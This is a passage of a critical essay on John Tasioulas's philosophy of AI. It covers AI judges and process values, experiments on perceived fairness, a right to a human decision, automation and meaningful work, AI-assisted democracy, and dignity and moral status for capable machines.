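This argument is persuasive for careers and marriages but much weaker for judges. The man asking for bail has no reason to care whether the decision helps the judge develop her character. Kahneman and his co-authors write that "judgment is not the place to express your individuality", and they are surely right about courtrooms. Tasioulas himself says autonomy has to be balanced against consistency, especially in public decisions.

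Tasioulas's second argument is that how someone reaches a decision could matter even if every case had one correct answer, so it does not depend on incommensurability. A patient with suspected cancer mainly wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether it comes from a doctor or a machine. But Tasioulas thinks that having a robot judge sentence a convicted defendant would sacrifice something important, even if the sentence were less biased and less noisy than a human judge's. The loss would be of what he calls process values, which include reasons the defendant can understand, a judge who is accountable for the decision, and reciprocity among citizens.

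The contrast with medicine is less sharp than it looks, because process matters there too, at least in choosing a treatment. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (2023), the chapter in which Tasioulas develops the argument, opens with a passage from Plato about two kinds of doctor. One prescribes to slaves by trial and error and explains nothing, while the other treats free citizens, explains the illness and prescribes only once the patient agrees. The contrast holds best for diagnosis, where there is a fact about the tumour to get right.

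### Judges and the rule of law

Tasioulas asks whether AI could replace judges, particularly appeal judges, and deliberately chooses a standard that favours AI. He adopts a "thin" account of the rule of law, which requires laws to be general, public, clear and stable, and officials to follow them, but does not require the laws to be just or democratic. A machine that never gets tired or takes bribes might be expected to do well by this standard.

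The law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a legal version of the Turing test, in which a machine could replace judges if expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. He argues that "what matters is the result, not the process". Tasioulas replies that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them, and that this purpose also bears on how a court reaches its decisions. He thinks machine judges fall short in three respects.

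**Explainability.** A company may keep its algorithm secret, or even its designers may not understand it. An explanation may also be too technical for the defendant, or may not justify the decision. For example, researchers found that a system for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the picture. A program called Lex Machina predicts the outcomes of patent cases from facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. This may work well, but the program isn't applying patent law. Tasioulas calls even a sound legal justification "fool's gold" if something else produced the decision.

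A human judge commits herself to a decision and is answerable for it. Tasioulas accepts that people are responsible for designing and adopting a machine, but he thinks this is a different kind of responsibility. If a machine imposes an eight-year sentence, the ministry that bought it can defend the purchase, but nobody there decided on eight years instead of six.

In a trial, the defendant argues that he obeyed the law, and the judge shows in her reasons that she has considered his arguments. Each recognizes the other as someone who can follow reasons. Tasioulas thinks this reciprocity has value even when the judge gets the law wrong, though gross injustice can destroy it.

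The first of these is the most vulnerable to technical progress. Tasioulas was writing about systems that find statistical patterns, and a language model can now set out reasons for its decision in ordinary legal prose. This largely gives the defendant something he can understand and challenge, but it does not show that those reasons produced the decision. The same doubt applies to human judges, who may decide first and find reasons later. Tasioulas concedes that this needs investigation and replies that a human judge can at least possibly realize the ideal, but that possibility does little for a defendant whose judge falls well short of it.

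Tasioulas leaves open the possibility of AI judges. He thinks faster and more accurate decisions could outweigh what is lost by replacing human judges, and he wants the question settled separately for each area of law. He cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. Without AI judges, many people in those countries may wait years for a decision.

### A judge's reply

Justice Kristina Stern of the New South Wales Court of Appeal responded to the chapter at an Australian Academy of Law event in September 2025. Her *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* (Stern 2025) is sympathetic but raises juries as a difficulty. The public accepts them even though they give no reasons and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. She suggests that the real problem with machines may be the absence of any human and moral framework rather than their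 inability to explain themselves.

Juries are a serious problem for the first two values, because jurors do not explain their verdicts or answer for them afterwards. They are less of a problem for reciprocity, which Tasioulas thinks juries can widen by letting ordinary citizens judge one another. But if reciprocity is what makes juries acceptable, then explanation is less essential than much of the chapter implies, at least where a judge presides and there is a right of appeal.

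Stern also warns of "technology creep", in which courts can truthfully say that judges still decide cases while software shapes their decisions. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to help filter appeals. Some American courts consult COMPAS, which predicts reoffending from a 137-item questionnaire. In China, a platform called Phoenix reportedly drafts judgments for a judge to review and sign, and courts have used it in more than 15,000 cases. Tasioulas's chapter is about outright replacement, so he says little about judges who sign judgments drafted by software.

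Finally, she argues that the comparison depends on the judges. Where a government controls the courts, a judge's stated reasons may conceal the real ones, and a machine might look better. But the same government could influence whoever builds the machine.

### Experiments on robot judges

Tasioulas cites a psychologist who reported that offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even though they knew a human might make more mistakes. He finds "more than a grain of wisdom" in this preference. Larger experiments have since tested how widely people share it.

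In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) gave 1,710 Americans a story about a man who receives an unfavorable decision. Depending on the version, he is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

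| Change in average fairness rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Traceable decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People saw algorithms as less fair than human decision-makers by about half a point, but a hearing and a traceable decision together offset that gap. In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human with neither, and they rated a human with both as fairer still.

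Some of the details fit poorly with Tasioulas's argument. If being judged by a machine is worse when a person's moral standing is at stake, the gap should be larger for manslaughter than for a camera. It was about 0.2 larger, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also estimated why people rated algorithms lower in the bail story. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29.3% of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective accounted for 12.0%, and beliefs about whether he had a voice for 2.0%. If these estimates are right, much of the gap might close as people came to trust the machines' accuracy. But the estimates depend on a statistical assumption that the researchers call strong and cannot verify. Also, a "traceable" decision in the experiment was one that people could follow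 on a flowchart, which is not the same as the justification Tasioulas wants.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a human judge who consults an algorithm's recommendation but has the final say. This removed the overall fairness gap, even when the judge barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap disappeared among white and conservative participants but only narrowed among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where a token human reviewer makes a bad algorithm look legitimate.

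People sometimes prefer an algorithm to a human decision-maker. In *Judged by Robots*, Locci and Massoni (2025) used a public good game, in which players can contribute to a common fund or keep their money and still benefit from what others put in. Players who had broken the rules preferred to be punished by an algorithm when the violation was serious and the severity of the penalty was uncertain. Participants generally rated human and algorithmic punishments as similarly fair, but they rated the human as fairer when the human chose a milder penalty. That fits Tasioulas's view that mercy has a place in judging. An earlier review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), also found mixed results, including a study of university admissions in which people rated algorithms as fairer.

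None of this can settle whether a human judge has a value that a machine lacks. A majority can be wrong about fairness, as the Roman crowd was, and Tasioulas's own views prevent him from treating popular preferences as the final test. Most of these participants were also reading about a stranger's case, with nothing at stake themselves. Perceptions still matter, because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair.

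The results still bear on the moral claim. Tasioulas introduces the contrast between cancer and sentencing as an intuition, and he treats the offenders' preference as a sign of a real value. If these intuitions count as evidence, so do those of people who care more about accuracy than about having a voice. His strongest reply comes from the 2026 experiments. Many participants were satisfied even when the judge barely looked at the recommendation, although such a judge offers the defendant little explanation or reciprocity. Their ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether those values are present.

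### A right to a human decision

In a 2024 white paper, *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Tasioulas and the classicist Josiah Ober proposed a qualified right to a human decision. The qualification fits the essay, which accepts the use of machines where they do enough good. According to *The right to human decision*, the European Union, the United States, China, the African Union and others have endorsed a version of the right, in which a person reviews important automated decisions and has the final say.

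Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, objects that lawmakers insist most on human involvement where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care and transport. If requiring a human reviewer makes a diagnosis less accurate, patients' health suffers. Tasioulas could agree about diagnosis, since he thinks accuracy may be all that matters there. The objection has less force in sentencing, where he thinks the process has value of its own, but even there it is fair to ask how many wrong sentences that value would justify.

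If such a right requires only that a person have the final say, a judge could satisfy it by signing a draft she has barely read. To protect what Tasioulas cares about, the right would have to give her enough time to hear the defendant's arguments and the power to reach a different decision, and require her to explain her decision in her own words.

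## Work, democracy and human dignity

Participation is the last of Tasioulas's three Ps. He thinks a good life consists largely of taking an active part in worthwhile things, as a judge does when she hears a defendant out and answers him in her own words. He applies this idea to jobs and politics as well as to courts.

### The happiness drug

Tasioulas imagines a government that puts a happiness drug in the water supply, so that everybody feels wonderful without having to do anything. He thinks these people lack the main part of well-being, "successful engagement with valuable pursuits", because well-being is not just an end state such as pleasure.

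The idea comes from his doctoral supervisor, Raz, who describes well-being in *The role of well-being* (2004) as the wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals. The drugged citizens fall short because they pursue nothing. A teacher who has come to hate teaching pursues something valuable, but not wholeheartedly. A man who gives his life to a worthless hobby may pursue it wholeheartedly and successfully and still have a poor life.

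The drug example is a stronger objection to theories based on pleasure than to those based on preferences. Most people would rather not live like that, so the drug would leave their preferences unfulfilled however good they felt. They could also reject the drugged life in Russell's test, where people compare films of whole lives. The example would challenge a preference theory only if the drug also stopped people wanting anything more. It would then be much like the case of the woman who has learned not to want an education.

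Raz's account can also seem to put too much weight on striving. Lying in the sun, hearing music and having loving parents are good for people who do little to bring them about. Tasioulas can accept this, because he treats activity as the core of well-being but not all of it. But these goods matter for the argument about work, since a life with less striving might have more of them.

### Work and basic income

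Tasioulas calls the workplace one of the most important sites of participation in modern societies. He cites a 2018 McKinsey estimate that machines could one day take over about 30% of the activities in 60% of occupations. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, employed or not, could replace the lost wages, but he says it would "hardly suffice" because people receive it passively.

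That reason is weak as it stands, because wages also just arrive in a bank account, and someone on a basic income can spend the day building boats. Tasioulas's better point is that a basic income might be enough if art, friendship, play or religion could soon give most of the people who lose their jobs what work used to give them, but that otherwise it solves only the problem of lost income.

Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, says more about what would need replacing. He thinks the core good of work is achievement, which he defines as using our powers to meet difficult challenges for a worthwhile end. The harder the challenge and the better the end, the greater the achievement. He thinks achievement also gives people the self-esteem to look one another in the eye as equals. He distrusts academics who assume that jobs without a degree requirement offer little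 chance of achievement, and says the problem with such jobs is often the pay and conditions.

Ober and Tasioulas also doubt that a generous basic income is practical. Automation often displaces workers without making firms much more productive, so there may not be enough money to fund one. A democracy might also stop paying for it after many citizens had lost their skills and standing. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in May 2024 that AI would raise GDP by only about 1% over ten years. He made this estimate before AI agents could do a skilled programmer's day of work, so it may be too low.

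They want AI to take over dangerous and demeaning tasks and make the remaining work more skilled. They also want workers to have a say in how employers use AI, as they do on the supervisory boards of German companies. This is attractive when a machine can do part of a job, but Tasioulas himself sees a difficulty when it can do all of it. If a government saved jobs by restricting AI, workers might find those jobs pointless, because they would know a machine could do them just as well and far more efficiently. He compares them to Soviet workers in unnecessary jobs the state had created. *All Play and No Work?*, a paper about "existential unemployment", extends the worry to research and art, where people find much of the meaning in their lives.

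### The case against work

John Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway, thinks people should welcome the end of work, by which he means anything people do for pay or in the hope of it. He accepts that many people like their jobs, but argues in *The Case Against Work*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, that the labour market treats most workers badly. Employers have power over their staff that few people would tolerate in a government. The insurer Aetna, for example, gave extra pay to staff who could show they were getting eight hours' sleep. Companies outsource more and more tasks, which leaves people on short contracts with few benefits. Work also occupies people's minds when they are away from it, and students learn to choose hobbies for their CVs. No worker can change this alone, because each still needs a job.

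These are good reasons to reform work, and Tasioulas, who wants more democratic workplaces, could accept all of them. To show that work should end, Danaher also has to show that people would live better without it. He sees an obstacle himself, because machines good enough to abolish drudgery would probably also take over scientific discovery and the relief of suffering.

Danaher (2019), in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, proposes that people turn to games. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits's view that playing a game means voluntarily taking on unnecessary obstacles. A golfer, for example, uses clubs to get the ball into the hole instead of carrying it there. Danaher thinks a life of games, with plenty of time for family and friends, would let people master difficult skills for their own sake. A blacksmith who makes swords by hand is almost playing a game already, since machines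 can make them more efficiently. He could make them with more care if he didn't have to sell them.

Danaher also argues from pluralism. If there are many goods and no clear ranking of the ways to combine them, a life of craft, play and friendship need not be worse than one built around a career. Tasioulas can't easily dismiss this argument, because he says much the same about choosing between careers.

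In Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka claims that games are good mainly because they are difficult, so doing well at them is an achievement. Tasioulas thinks their main good is play itself. His counterexample to Hurka, which Ridge (2021) recounts in *Games and the Good Life*, is a man called Joe who tries to count the blades of grass on as many lawns as he can in a year. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day and fasts every other day. He becomes very good at it, but Tasioulas sees almost no value in what he does. If Joe did it for fun in his free time, with other people, it would begin to look like play, and his skill might then count as an achievement.

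This example shows that difficulty alone is not enough, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace nursing with arbitrary challenges. But it also means that play is good in itself and can make achievements possible, so a life of games would not be like Joe's. Tasioulas therefore has to rely on a comparison. He and Ober say that for most people, skill at chess or golf could not satisfactorily replace what a nurse, plumber or teacher achieves, because their work has a more valuable end.

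Hurka agrees with the comparison. In his half of *Games and the Good*, he says that winning a chess tournament is a lesser achievement than winning an equally difficult political struggle that frees a nation. But he adds that the extra value depends on there being a need to meet. If people could cure every disease by pushing a button, someone who went through all the procedures of medicine would be playing a game, and would miss the good of curing anyone. It would still be wrong to keep a disease going so that doctors have something to achieve.

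Keeping a person in a job that a machine can do equally well does not preserve the achievement Tasioulas values, which is a serious problem for his hope of preserving work. His argument is stronger where it matters that a person does the work, as it may in teaching or caring for someone. It is also strong during a long transition, when some people would still have important work and others would have lost theirs.

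Danaher cites basic income experiments in which recipients invested in themselves and their families rather than becoming idle. These results ease the worry that a basic income makes people lazy, but the recipients could still take jobs and lived among people who had them. Danaher admits that settling the matter would take an experiment in which hardly anyone has a job, and that nobody can run one yet.

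### Can an AI stand in for the voters?

Tasioulas gives two reasons for valuing participation in politics. A large and varied group can decide better than a few experts because its members know different things, an idea Aristotle illustrated with a dinner to which everyone contributes. Taking part also affirms that citizens are free and equal. If only the quality of decisions mattered, a good enough machine could make them instead, and many people seem willing to let it. In a poll Tasioulas cites, 51% of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI.

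In *The classical key to the AI revolution*, published in Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas imagines a system that collects every citizen's preferences and selects the option with the most support. He objects that democracy depends on people's considered judgments about the common good, which may differ from what they want for themselves. Even if the system could identify those judgments, they might not have come from informed debate among equals. He also sees democracy as a way for citizens to decide things together and be accountable for their decisions.

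Engineers could at least partly meet the first two objections by having people debate an issue and then asking them what they think is best for everyone, but this would not meet the last objection. Suppose a system could predict the result of a referendum perfectly, and the government cancelled the vote to save money. The outcome would be the same, but the citizens would not have decided it.

This seems right, but it also counts against parliaments, where voters choose other people to make the decisions. Ober and Tasioulas accept this, saying that most people in modern democracies are too passive to be citizens in Aristotle's sense and really live in an oligarchy. Someone who likes parliaments can resist this conclusion and still reject the machine, because voters can question and remove their representatives.

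In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas warned that social media could damage democracy by spreading disinformation. In the Engelsberg Ideas essay, he calls the fear that AI will trick people into electing authoritarians overblown. He says people are, if anything, too sceptical of information that conflicts with their beliefs. He attributes populism partly to unequal income growth. Between 1980 and 2014, American national income grew by 61%, but the income of the poorest half grew by only 1%. He worries more about companies taking over the work of governments. For example, Meta has an Oversight Board of around two dozen experts, and he asks why a wider range of people should not help decide what the company owes its users.

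Tasioulas thinks AI could help citizens take part in democratic decisions, and his model is ancient Athens. There, a Council of 500 chosen by lottery set the agenda for assemblies of 6,000 to 8,000 citizens. In a modern state, AI could select random groups of citizens to advise on an issue, explain the issue in a way that suits each person, and circulate proposals. It could also measure how many people support each proposal and how strongly. He cites the Pol.is platform in Taiwan as evidence that such tools can work.

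Measuring the strength of support comes close to adding up preferences, though citizens in this scheme still debate and vote. Whoever controlled the explanations would also have a great deal of influence, and Ober and Tasioulas warn that an elite could monopolize the tool.

One such tool, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, drafts a statement from the opinions of a group's members, then revises it in response to their criticism. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) summarizes a controlled experiment on the machine that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published in 2024. The machine helped people find common ground better than human mediators did. The revised statements won more approval than the first drafts, and the groups ended up less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised statements gave minority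 opinions more than proportional weight.

This supports Tasioulas's hope that AI can help people deliberate on a large scale. But approving a statement in an experiment is much easier than accepting a law that raises your taxes. The participants also put their arguments to a machine instead of to one another, which leaves out some of the reciprocity he values. The extra weight for minorities might protect people whom a majority would ignore, but it departs from political equality, and citizens should decide whether they want it.

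### Aristotle and intelligent tools

In their 2024 white paper, *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, Ober and Tasioulas turn these views into a general theory. Human beings are by nature rational and social animals who communicate through language. They flourish by using these capacities, and a political community exists to make that possible for every member. AI systems should therefore be "intelligent tools" that help people use their capacities more fully. They should not replace friends, lovers or fellow citizens.

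In 2022, Tasioulas said that activity is at the core of well-being. The white paper explains that a passive life leaves a person's distinctive capacities unused. This explanation assumes more than the 2022 essay did. It relies on a shared human nature and on objective truths about what is good for beings with that nature. It also commits the state to promoting flourishing, whereas Rawls wanted the state to stay neutral between ideas of the good life.

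Appealing to human nature is risky, as Aristotle did so to defend slavery and the exclusion of women from politics. Ober and Tasioulas call these views grotesque mistakes and say that any account of human nature must be open to revision. They also say that such an account includes judgments about what is good for people, as well as biology. This makes their account more plausible but weaker as an argument, because someone who thinks an idle life can be good will reject their description of human nature.

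They also criticize "safety" as the main aim of regulation, as in the title of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They think this focus draws attention to the risk of death and injury and away from privacy, working conditions and the question of what AI is good for. They also think it makes regulation look like product testing, which experts can handle, although regulation involves choices between values that citizens should make. These are fair criticisms of safety as the only aim, but a government can treat safety as a minimum and pursue other goods too.

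Ober and Tasioulas are less persuasive about catastrophe. In *Why AI Needs Aristotle*, a preview of the white paper, they call anxiety about human extinction "rather far-fetched". In the white paper, they doubt that a true AGI could be so morally obtuse that it would kill everyone to make paper clips. But they also say that people in AI usually conceive of intelligence as what Aristotle called cleverness, the ability to find effective means to any end. Russell fears exactly this kind of machine, one that is very clever but has no moral understanding, and it would be dangerous whether or not it deserved to be called an AGI.

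### Dignity and machines that reason

At the end of the essay, Tasioulas asks what gives every human being inherent value, or dignity. He considers an answer from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator, Klara, is an "Artificial Friend". She suggests that what makes a person special is in the love others have for them, not inside the person.

Tasioulas replies that this may be circular, because it is unclear how other people's love could give someone value unless those people already had value. A defender of Klara might say that love can create value, much as a shared history makes an ordinary ring precious to a couple. His other objection is harder to answer. Everyone is supposed to have equal dignity, but some people are loved much more than others, and some are not loved at all.

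A God who loved every person equally would solve that problem, and Tasioulas notes that Klara, who runs on solar power, treats the sun as something like a god. But he thinks this answer raises its own difficulties, and he would like to know whether a broadly naturalistic account could explain dignity instead. He does not provide one, saying only that rational capacities play a prominent part in raising human dignity above that of other beings known to us, and that animals may have a dignity of their own.

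If reasoning matters this much, a machine that could reason as people do would have a claim to similar dignity. Tasioulas could avoid this conclusion by saying that only members of the human species count, but then he would have to explain why biology should matter so much. In the white paper, he and Ober accept that a true AGI would very probably have moral status and perhaps rights. They conclude that nobody should try to build one, and that if someone did, it would be wrong to use it as a tool.

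In 2022, Tasioulas could treat this as a distant problem. As of December 2026, the leading AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that build them. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with AI appeared in November. They still do some open-ended research worse than people, so it is debatable whether they count as AGI. But they are certainly not narrow AI, and it is no longer reasonable to set AGI aside as beyond the foreseeable future.

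Much of Tasioulas's ethics still holds after this change. It would still be wrong to feed people to lions for a crowd's pleasure, and citizens would still have a reason to govern themselves even if machines governed better. His argument about work is more vulnerable, because he hoped that AI would mostly assist people, and mathematicians and programmers now face a real prospect of the pointlessness he feared. His view that AGI distracts from more urgent questions has also lost its main support.

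The idea of intelligent tools depends most of all on the premise that machines lack the capacities that matter. Ober and Tasioulas argue in the white paper that current systems lack understanding and common sense and cannot question the goals people give them. They may still be right about goals, because a machine's proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not show that it can ask whether its goals are worth pursuing. But they also point out that Aristotle, who thought some people were slaves by nature, admitted that observers could not tell such people from anyone else. If a machine acquired the capacities that matter, its owners would have a strong interest in continuing to call it a tool, and Ober and Tasioulas offer no test that would prove the owners wrong.
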